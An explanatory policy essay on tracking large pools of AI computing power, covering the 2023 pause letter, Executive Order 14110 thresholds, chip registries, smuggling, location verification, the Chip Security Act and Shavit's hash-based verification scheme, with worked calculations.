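# Tracking large pools of computing power: the case for and against the 2023 pause letter's demand

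## What the letter asked for and what tracking compute means

Compute tracking means official monitoring of who holds large amounts of computing power for AI, where that power is and, in stronger versions, what its owners use it for. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter, which has drawn more than 31,000 signatures, is best known for its main demand, a pause of at least six months in training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It also lists rules that developers and policymakers should work on in parallel with the pause, including "oversight and tracking" of highly capable AI systems and of "large pools of computational capability".

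The clause gives no number for "large" and no reason to track pools. The reason came nine days later, when the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained what "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean in practice. Most researchers, it said, regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for how powerful the resulting system is, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. This argument is about runs rather than hardware, but it bears on the clause because a very large run needs a very large pool of hardware for weeks or months. An official who knows where the pools are therefore has a short list of places where the next such system could come from.

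### Compute, chips and training runs

"Compute" means the computing power used to train or run AI. Its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a task, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed.

An AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A training run is the long computation that produces those weights by adjusting them a little at a time while processing huge amounts of data. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model each time someone uses it. Training and inference can use the same hardware, so an observer cannot tell from a data centre's size alone which one it is running.

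That hardware is the AI chip, a data-centre processor built for AI work, unlike the graphics card in a home computer. Nvidia's H100, a standard example, performs about 10^15 operations per second. A single H100 would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, the size of training run that US rules later singled out, so developers network thousands of chips into a cluster that works as one machine. The letter calls such a cluster a large pool of computational capability.

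### From the letter to a programme

In April 2023 the Future of Life Institute followed the letter with *Policymaking in the Pause*, a much more specific brief for governments. The second of its seven recommendations is to regulate access to computational power. The brief argues that the amount of compute largely corresponds to a system's abilities and the size of its risks, and that governments can monitor compute more easily than talent, data or algorithms because it is fairly easy to measure and the supply chain for advanced AI is highly centralised. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and co-authors developed this reasoning into a full argument in 2024.

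The institute then asked governments for several quite different things:

- to let organisations use large amounts of specialised compute only after they complete a risk assessment, with a plan for reducing the risks;
- to monitor the use of compute at data centres within their own borders;
- to regulate the chip supply chain so that firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, can alert regulators to an unauthorised large training run (here the institute pointed to a design by Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard);
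- to extend know-your-customer rules, under which a seller must establish who is buying, to high-volume suppliers of components and to companies that rent out large amounts of cloud compute.

The programme was partly a response to a gap in existing law. The United States had required export licences for many of these components since 2022, but only for certain destinations. The licences gave officials little information about equipment accumulating inside the United States, and the institute noted that companies in the restricted countries had got around them by renting compute from cloud providers. The institute also conceded that better chips and algorithms would reduce the resources needed for training. It still expected that only the richest developers would be able to build the most powerful systems, and much of the programme depends on that expectation.

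### Five measures under one name

People on both sides of the debate use "tracking" to mean any of at least five measures. The measures differ in what a government would learn, and even more in how much it would have to intrude.

| Measure | What the government would have | What it would still lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registry of chips | A list of who owns each AI chip and where it is, with updates on resale | Whether the chips work together, and on what |
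| Reporting of clusters | The owner, location and total speed of each large installation | What the cluster runs, and any chips outside large clusters |
| Reporting of training runs | A developer's notice that it plans or has carried out a run above a set size | Any run that a developer keeps quiet about |
| Monitoring of what chips compute | Evidence about the work itself, from the chips or the data centre | Any view of chips outside the scheme |
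| Limits on compute | A licence, cap or ban above a set amount | A way to detect breaches, unless it adds one of the other measures |

The letter's wording plainly covers the reporting of clusters, since nobody can track large pools without knowing that they exist and who has them. A registry of chips would be one way to track them, but the wording does not require one, because a government can count a pool without recording serial numbers. Reporting of training runs fits under the other half of the clause, the tracking of "highly capable AI systems", though a run that has not started has produced no system to track. The wording is loosest on monitoring. "Oversight" of a pool could mean an annual form or an inspector reading logs, and a signatory could have had either in mind.

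The letter includes limits on compute, but not in this clause. The pause is itself a temporary limit on training. The institute also quoted an OpenAI statement that the most advanced efforts should at some point agree to limit the growth of compute for new models, and replied that they should do so now.

An objection to chips that report to regulators applies to the April brief, which asks for them, but not necessarily to the March letter. Someone who defends tracking as a harmless list of very large data centres is defending the letter's minimum demand, but not the brief's programme.

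### Executive Order 14110

The demand came closest to becoming US law on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require two kinds of report under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law granting the president powers over industry for national defence.

The cluster report required any company or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to disclose the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The other report applied to companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models or showed an intent to. It covered training under way or planned, who held the weights, how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. The order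 created no registry of chips, no monitoring of what chips compute and no limit, so a company that filed its report could carry on.

The order left the technical definitions to the Commerce Department and supplied interim ones. A model counted if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

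How big is that? At 10^15 operations per second for each H100, the cluster threshold works out as

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 10^5, or about 100,000 chips.

Running flat out, such a cluster would finish a run at the reporting threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

Real clusters never reach their theoretical maximum speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. At 30% of that maximum, the same run takes about 39 days.

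The figure of 100,000 depends on the numerical precision at which operations are counted, and Data Center Dynamics noted in *Biden AI executive order* that it was unclear which precision the government expected companies to use. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 runs roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so about 50,000 of them would have crossed the threshold on an 8-bit count.

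The two thresholds also left a gap. A developer with 30,000 H100s at 30% use could complete a 10^26 run in a little over four months, and would have had to report the run to the government but not the cluster. A company with 60,000 H100s in each of two data centres would also have stayed under the cluster threshold, because it applied to each data centre separately. A developer could therefore have avoided reporting its hardware by training more slowly or splitting its chips between sites, and officials would have had to rely on its own account of the run.

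The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules for US cloud companies. The companies would have to report any foreign person who rented their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity, and make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities.

Some of this took effect in January 2024, when companies began reporting, according to Boak (2024) in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a standing rule that would have required reports on frontier models and computing clusters, according to Shepardson in *US proposes requiring reporting for advanced AI, cloud providers*. The rule was still only proposed when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now lists the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy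 Development and Use* of AI as defunct.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

As far as the public record shows, nothing has replaced the cluster report. No US federal rule in force in early December 2026 appears to require a company to report a large AI cluster on US soil to the government. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list that runs to early August, lists only one enacted statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

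Newer federal measures apply to models or to foreign countries. The order that President Trump signed in June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to new models before release and expressly rules out licensing, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A Senate bill would make such access compulsory for at least 21 days, as King & Spalding explain in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. California's law likewise places duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review's summary.

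In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its control of chip sales to data centres abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). One provision covers chip transfers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (EconoTimes, 2026) mentions an exception for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. An American company may therefore have to file reports to use that exception in Malaysia, but none for a cluster in Texas.

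The nearest thing to domestic cluster tracking is now coming from the government's energy statistics agency. On 27 November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a yearly survey of every US data centre with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. One megawatt can power fewer than 1,500 H100s, so the survey would reach far below the old cluster threshold. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency expects about 1,400 respondents and would publish the results only in aggregate, under a confidentiality law. The notice leaves open whether answering would be compulsory, although EIA had earlier written to Senator Elizabeth Warren that it planned a mandatory survey. Its voluntary pilots, which EIA (2026) announced in March, included questions on servers.

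The US federal energy regulator has approved a requirement that utilities list customers drawing 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on the legal news site JD Supra. According to the same report, Congress passed an act on 1 December that adds computing sites to an existing energy form. Separate reliability rules for computing sites of 50 megawatts or more went to the federal regulator in November, as Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. A House bill would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

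A cluster at the old threshold would almost certainly appear on a 50-megawatt register. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. But a register of loads shows only how much power a site draws, not how many AI chips it holds or who rents them, and a large cryptocurrency mine can draw just as much.

It is less clear whether any government outside the United States requires cluster reports. The European Union's compute threshold, like California's, applies to models rather than clusters. Compute Forecast's *Singapore’s AI Data Center Standard* presents Singapore's licensing of AI data centres as a template for compute permits, but it is an opinion piece and weak evidence of a legal duty to report.

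### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI. Nolan (2026) stressed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask anyone to slow down now.

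The frontier lab employees' open letter, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, does not mention compute, chips or data centres. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute demanded a pause and named tracking compute as one of the means of governing AI. The employees asked for the ability to slow down later without saying how, which probably attracted more signatures. Those signatures should not be counted as support for monitoring compute.

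Still, the request is hard to meet without verification. Nolan reported that experts think no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the labs want government-backed rules that can confirm a slowdown is happening. Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called for stronger domestic transparency about frontier training, which is close to having labs report their training runs. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the statement too mild, objected to its phrase about strengthening oversight and asked how oversight would solve the problem. The same question applies to any rule that requires reporting without setting a limit.

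*How to pace the US frontier*, a later paper from the AI Futures Project, defines "pacing" as controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are created. The definition doesn't mention hardware. The think tank IFP, in a report responding to the employees, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

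## Whether large pools of chips can be found and kept in view

Tracking works only if officials can find the pools, count them and notice when chips leave. Sastry, Heim and colleagues make the fullest case that officials can do this in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper with nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They start from the three technical inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone with a dataset, an algorithm or the file of weights that makes up a finished model can copy it at almost no cost and keep the original. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that somebody has to make, ship, house and power.

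The authors name four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs:

- It is *detectable*, because training or running a leading model often takes thousands of AI chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of power.
- It is *excludable*, because a seller or a government can keep a physical chip out of someone's hands.
- It is *quantifiable*, because people can easily measure, report and verify it.
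- It has a *concentrated supply chain*, in which a few companies dominate several key steps.

The argument for tracking chips also works only if the most capable models need a great deal of compute. Sastry and colleagues defend that premise for frontier models only. They concede that some narrow systems with dangerous abilities may need little compute, and that better algorithms and hardware are a problem for their approach.

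The paper's fairly modest conclusion is that compute can help governments do three things. *Visibility* is the ability to track and assess how people develop and use advanced AI. *Allocation* is influence over which systems get built, when and by whom, for example through subsidised compute for beneficial research. *Enforcement* is the ability to make developers comply, for instance with chips whose networking hardware limits how many can work together. The letter's tracking clause belongs under visibility. The pause itself fits better under allocation, where the paper lists "changing the overall pace of AI progress" as an option. The paper's nineteen authors differ widely on which of these measures, if any, would be desirable, so not all of them necessarily endorse tracking.

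### Cloud reports, customer checks and a registry

The least intrusive way to gain visibility is to estimate each developer's abilities from public information about its compute, which needs no new law. The most intrusive is to monitor what the chips compute. Most of the practical debate is about two measures in between: compulsory reports from cloud companies and developers, and an international registry of AI chips.

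Cloud reporting can cover the many developers who rent their compute. Cloud companies bill customers by use, so they already know roughly how much compute each one consumes. A reporting rule requires them to give the government that figure when it exceeds a threshold. A know-your-customer rule, like the one Executive Order 14110 would have applied to foreign customers, requires them to identify the customer. The reports need to go to a single office, because no cloud company can see what its customers rent from competitors.

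Developers that own their data centres, as Google and Meta do, have no outside compute provider to check them. A registry covers them too, because it tracks every chip from the factory onwards, whoever owns it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and verification schemes, and found a registry of chip locations in seven of them and a know-your-customer rule for compute providers in only two.

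A registry would be workable only if few factories made AI chips, and in 2026 the supply chain is still about as narrow as Sastry and colleagues described. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory, with no alternative at comparable scale. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A registry that began at TSMC's packaging plants would probably cover most new frontier chips, but it would miss every chip already sold.

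Quantifiability holds up too, apart from the executive order's ambiguity over numerical precision, which a better-drafted rule would fix.

### How many chips are already in view

Koopmanschap and Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory use counts by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. The facilities it has identified hold only 15%, or about 3 million chips. Of the 4.5 million without a traced owner, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

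The 15% understates how well a government could track chips. Epoch AI worked from outside, using permits, company documents and satellite images, and looked only for large sites. A government can order companies on its own soil to report where their chips are. For domestic tracking, which is what the letter's clause most obviously means, the 78% is the more useful figure, because the government can question a known owner directly. If the chips are in a rival country that is unwilling to disclose them, officials have to search much as Epoch AI did, though with help from intelligence agencies.

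Satellites are the obvious tool, since they can be used without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Data centres are recognisable mostly by their cooling equipment, which is less distinctive at smaller sites.

| Size in H100s | Power | What is visible from outside | Estimated data centres worldwide of at least this power |
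| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, odd for so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning on something the size of a shipping container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Electricity records also reveal large pools more easily than small ones. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, but a load of about 100 kilowatts does not, because millions of ordinary commercial customers draw that much.

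The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is limited. It comes from one piece of open research, a program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below, but only four were below. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if owners are trying to hide them, we cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

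Is 10 megawatts good enough? It is a tenth of the size at which the 2023 executive order required a cluster report, so for pools on that scale the answer is yes. At 30% of their theoretical speed, 10,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^26 operations in

10^26 ÷ (10^4 × 10^15 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or nearly 13 months.

The same site would take about 39 days to complete a run of 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold for models. The objection that chips can be hidden is therefore weak for the very largest runs, but it quickly gets stronger as the runs that matter get smaller.

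### Why finding hidden chips fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten generalize this point by splitting the enforcement of an international agreement into three problems. Inspectors must make sure that monitored facilities follow the rules and that newly made chips go only to monitored facilities, and they must find existing chips that nobody has declared.

If less compute is enough to break the agreement, checking declared facilities becomes more expensive because there are more of them, but inspectors can still watch each chip. Tracking new chips also stays feasible, because they come from the same few factories regardless of the size of the order. Someone might eventually build a secret chip factory, but it would be larger and easier to spot than the small data centres it supplied. Searching for undeclared chips becomes harder, because smaller sites leave fewer signs, such as heat, power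 demand, building permits and talkative employees, and more innocent buildings look like them. One of the eight proposals would monitor any cluster above 16 H100s, a threshold far below what a satellite could detect.

If every new chip goes into a monitored facility, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. This is a good argument for starting a registry early, because each year without one adds to the stock of chips that inspectors would later have to look for. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility. They set aside law, commerce and national sovereignty, any of which could stop a scheme before technical obstacles do, and they leave out consumer graphics cards.

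Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that a well-funded developer could spread large-scale training over many small sites and so escape rules that look only for large clusters. The proposed countermeasures are whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and registration thresholds that take account of a cluster's memory as well as its computing speed. Most of these do not depend on the size of any site, because a company that buys a great many chips leaves invoices and has employees who know about the purchase, wherever the chips go. If Rahman is right, a registry of chips would be considerably more useful than a list of large data centres, though the letter's wording strictly requires only the list.

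### Smuggling

The United States has tested excludability in practice since 2022, when it began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The results are mixed at best. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) about *Tracking AI Chips*, a report he wrote with two colleagues. The interview cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

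The estimate is very uncertain. US indictments and investigative journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security have built statistical models to estimate the rest, but nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected. Feldgoise offers 50% and 90% as possibilities, which would make the true total twice or ten times the detected amount.

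The way AI chips are made and sold helps smugglers. Most AI chips sold abroad are designed by American companies but made outside the United States, beyond the easy reach of US law enforcement. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and it can be diverted at any of those sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has so few resources that cracking down on smuggling has been almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

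Still, 450,000 chips are only about 2% of Epoch AI's world total, if the two counts are comparable. Export controls have kept many chips from willing buyers, but they are not reliable enough for a government to assume that a rival has no large undeclared cluster. Feldgoise thinks that smuggling cannot be prevented completely and that the realistic aim is to break up the large rings.

### How a location check works

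CSET's researchers reviewed five ways to check where chips are after they leave the warehouse: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The only methods that passed were physical inspections and a delay-based form of geolocation that CSET calls ping-based location verification.

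In a delay-based check, a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If *t* is the time for the round trip and *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, the chip can be no further away than

*d* = *c* × *t* ÷ 2.

If a chip replies to a server within one millisecond, it is within 150 kilometres of that server. A cheat can add delay but cannot remove it. A chip in Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so its reply to a server there takes at least 17 milliseconds, and no software can make it appear to be in Singapore. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, therefore judges delay-based checks difficult to fake. They are much less precise than GPS, but export officials only need to know which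 country a chip is in. The institute suggests combining the checks with a central chip registry, so that officials know where each chip is supposed to be.

The weak point is confirming that the reply the server receives comes from the right chip. Current designs rely on a secret cryptographic key stored on the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the key, which would compromise the check. They propose identifying chips by small differences in the hardware. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

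CSET's researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. Feldgoise nevertheless told Tavenner that delay-based checks have serious limitations, and he recommends supplementing them with inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tool

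The Chip Security Act is the main attempt to put location checks into law. It is an export control measure meant to keep American chips away from China, whereas the letter addressed dangerous systems from any developer, including American ones. The Act would apply to chips that leave the United States, so it would not cover domestic clusters, however large. It matters here mainly because it could fund the tools that a wider registry would need and test them at scale.

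Congress had not passed the Act by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March. In July the Office of Senator Jim Banks, in *Tech* (2026), circulated a news report that the bill would go into the Senate's annual defence bill with two other chip measures, and Huizenga, a Michigan Republican in the House, offered his own chip security amendment in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. American Compass, a conservative think tank, publicised a letter urging Congress to keep all three Senate measures in the final text, which negotiators expected to release in December. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed including a group of chip bills in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), a summary of a Politico report that does not name the bills.

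The House committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Options include delay-based checks, site audits, and certification by a company that controls the chips. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be a surprise, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them.

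Supporters of location verification say the burden is small. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that a software update could locate a chip to within about 50 miles, that working prototypes already run on H100s, and that the bill does not require a way to switch chips off. The fund also expects verification to help American exporters, because officials would have less reason to restrict sales to a whole region if they could see that chips sold to an ally stayed there.

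The industry's trade associations reply that the technology has never worked at global scale, that many data centres have no outside network connection, and that tracking would make American chips less competitive. The bill's audit option would cover disconnected sites, at some cost. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, has since said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

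Less than three weeks later, on 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and covers more than 100,000 chips so far. That is about one in 200 of the world's frontier AI chips. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the new compliance programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The company had an obvious motive, since hearings on smuggling were about to begin. Even so, it is now hard to argue that checking the location of connected chips is infeasible,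 although it remains unclear how well the checks would withstand a determined smuggler.

Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that the location of a chip in Singapore doesn't reveal whether it is serving an American company's local customers or an intermediary with ties to China. Senators share this concern. At the 3 December hearing, transcribed in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips would pass a location check because they are where their owners say they are. To find out who is using them, officials have to ask the cloud company, which is the purpose of a know-your-customer rule.

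## Whether chip use can be checked without exposing private work

Under a know-your-customer rule, officials can learn who rents a chip, but not necessarily what the customer is computing. A government that sets rules for training runs must therefore trust what developers report or find a way to check the computation itself. Critics of compute tracking object most strongly to such checks.

### The objection

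The most developed version of this argument is in Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can guarantee that a pen or a computer is. A regulator that insists on safety will therefore limit the public to narrow services such as ChatGPT, while the companies behind them keep the full models. If AI becomes very powerful, those companies will too. Licensing makes this worse, because newcomers need permission to compete, and the board that grants it could become the most powerful group in the world.

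Howard also thinks that monitoring can't stay limited. In April 2023, the Future of Life Institute recommended a design from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) that applies only to AI chips. The paper leaves out personal computers because policing them would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard replies that control can't work unless it covers them, since gamers around the world could pool their graphics cards over the internet to train a model. On this view, effective monitoring would have to include home computers, which would create a surveillance state.

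Thierer (2023) worries more about governments than companies. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Thierer warns that mass surveillance of computing could lead to repressive state control of communication and movement. Thierer also predicts that developers would abandon useful research for fear of losing trade secrets to the officials watching them. In *Event Video Debating Frontier AI Regulation*, a September 2023 post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, Thierer called authoritarian control over computation a "very real existential risk".

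Thierer mainly criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance of dangerous research, which goes far beyond counting chips, but the point about trade secrets applies to both. A leading model can cost more than $100 million to train, and anyone who copies its weights file has the model.

Nvidia adds a security argument. In the summer of 2025 a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The company's chief security officer responded in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a built-in kill switch would create a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws.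 The statement accepts optional software that the customer controls. Nvidia later decided to require some foreign customers to use its location tool, which is in tension with that principle.

### Hashes, snapshots and reruns

Shavit tries to show that a government could confirm, without seeing anybody's model or data, that nobody had used large numbers of AI chips for a forbidden training run. A party called the Prover must show that it kept the rules, and another called the Verifier checks. The Verifier could be a regulator dealing with a domestic company, or a foreign government dealing with a rival. Shavit assumes the Prover will cheat if it can do so unnoticed, perhaps with help from a state's hackers.

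The design depends on hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. Anyone who has a file can recompute its hash, but in practice nobody can recover the file from the hash or find a different file with the same hash. A developer can therefore hand over a hash now, keep the file secret, and prove later which file it had.

The scheme works as follows:

1. Governments keep a registry of AI chips and their owners, which Shavit calls a directory.
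2. At random times, the chip's firmware briefly stops its work, copies the model weights in its memory to the owner's own storage and saves a hash of that snapshot. If the times were predictable, the owner could swap in innocent weights just before each one.
3. The Prover keeps a transcript of every training run, made up of the settings, the data in the order the model processed it, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals. The Verifier gets only hashes of these.
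4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory and examine them in the data centre or at a neutral site. They check the serial number, read the saved hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. The Prover loads the real transcript onto an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, then reruns a few segments of the training that the Verifier has chosen. Each rerun should end very close to the next saved copy of the weights, and the relevant one should also match the snapshot from the chip.

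A snapshot can identify a training run even though each chip holds only a fragment of the model. The settings and data determine the weights almost completely, so a different run is extremely unlikely to produce the same millions of numbers. Small hardware variations make identical runs diverge, so the match is only approximate. Rerunning only segments avoids repeating the whole run, which would take as much computation as the original.

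| Stage | What the Verifier learns | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directory | Who owns each chip | What the chip does |
| Snapshot | A hash of some of the weights | The weights |
| Transcript | More hashes, and perhaps how far the weights moved between saved copies | The data, settings and weights |
| Inspection | Whether the owner still has the chip and has tampered with it | The contents of storage drives, which the owner can remove first |
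| Rerun | Whether the transcript passed, and whether the run kept each agreed rule | The rest of the transcript |

How much the Verifier learns from the last stage depends on the rule being checked. To check a limit on training compute, the Verifier needs to know only the size of the training run. Shavit also allows for rules about the training data or the model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities, and checking those reveals more.

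### How many chips inspectors would need to examine

Why inspect chips physically, if they can report their own hashes? An owner with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its security, but most ways of doing so leave physical damage that an inspector could find. Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, only enough to catch one from each forbidden run. Shavit gives the number as

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] · (Tm/T)

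where

- s is the number of chips that inspectors examine in each monitoring period;
- p is the probability of catching a forbidden run that the Verifier wants;
- H is the size of run, in FLOP, above which the rules apply;
- a is the number of FLOP that one chip can perform in a day;
- T is the length of the training run in days;
- C is the total number of chips in the stockpile;
- f is the average number of snapshots that each chip saves per day;
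- Tm is the length of a monitoring period in days.

H/(aT) is the smallest number of chips that could perform H operations in T days, so H/(aTC) is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tm) is the chance that the chip saved at least one snapshot during the period. If a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, that chance is 95% over a 30-day period.

Shavit's worked example assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. For a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to make roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, that takes about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

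The same formula can be applied to today's stock of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Treating each as an H100, with p = 0.9, f = 0.1 and T = Tm = 30 days, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs at least 38,600 chips, or about one in 520. Inspectors would have to examine about 1,270 chips every 30 days, or 15,400 a year. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, they would have to examine about 154,000 a year. At Shavit's rate, this would take 15 inspectors for the larger run or 154 for the smaller, a small agency in either case. But the workload is inversely proportional to H, the size of the run, so it would grow if better algorithms reduced the compute that a dangerous model needs.

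The guarantee behind these numbers covers only runs of at least twice H. A snapshot taken before a run reaches H cannot show that the run went on to reach it, because the developer might have stopped there. To get the same guarantee for every run of 10^26 FLOP, the Verifier would have to set H at half that size, which would double the inspections to about 30,900 a year.

Someone breaking the rules would gain little by changing the number of chips or the length of the run. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because inspectors get more rounds of sampling, and that using more chips for less time raises it. The calculation treats the world's chips as one stockpile because several companies could each contribute a few to a shared run.

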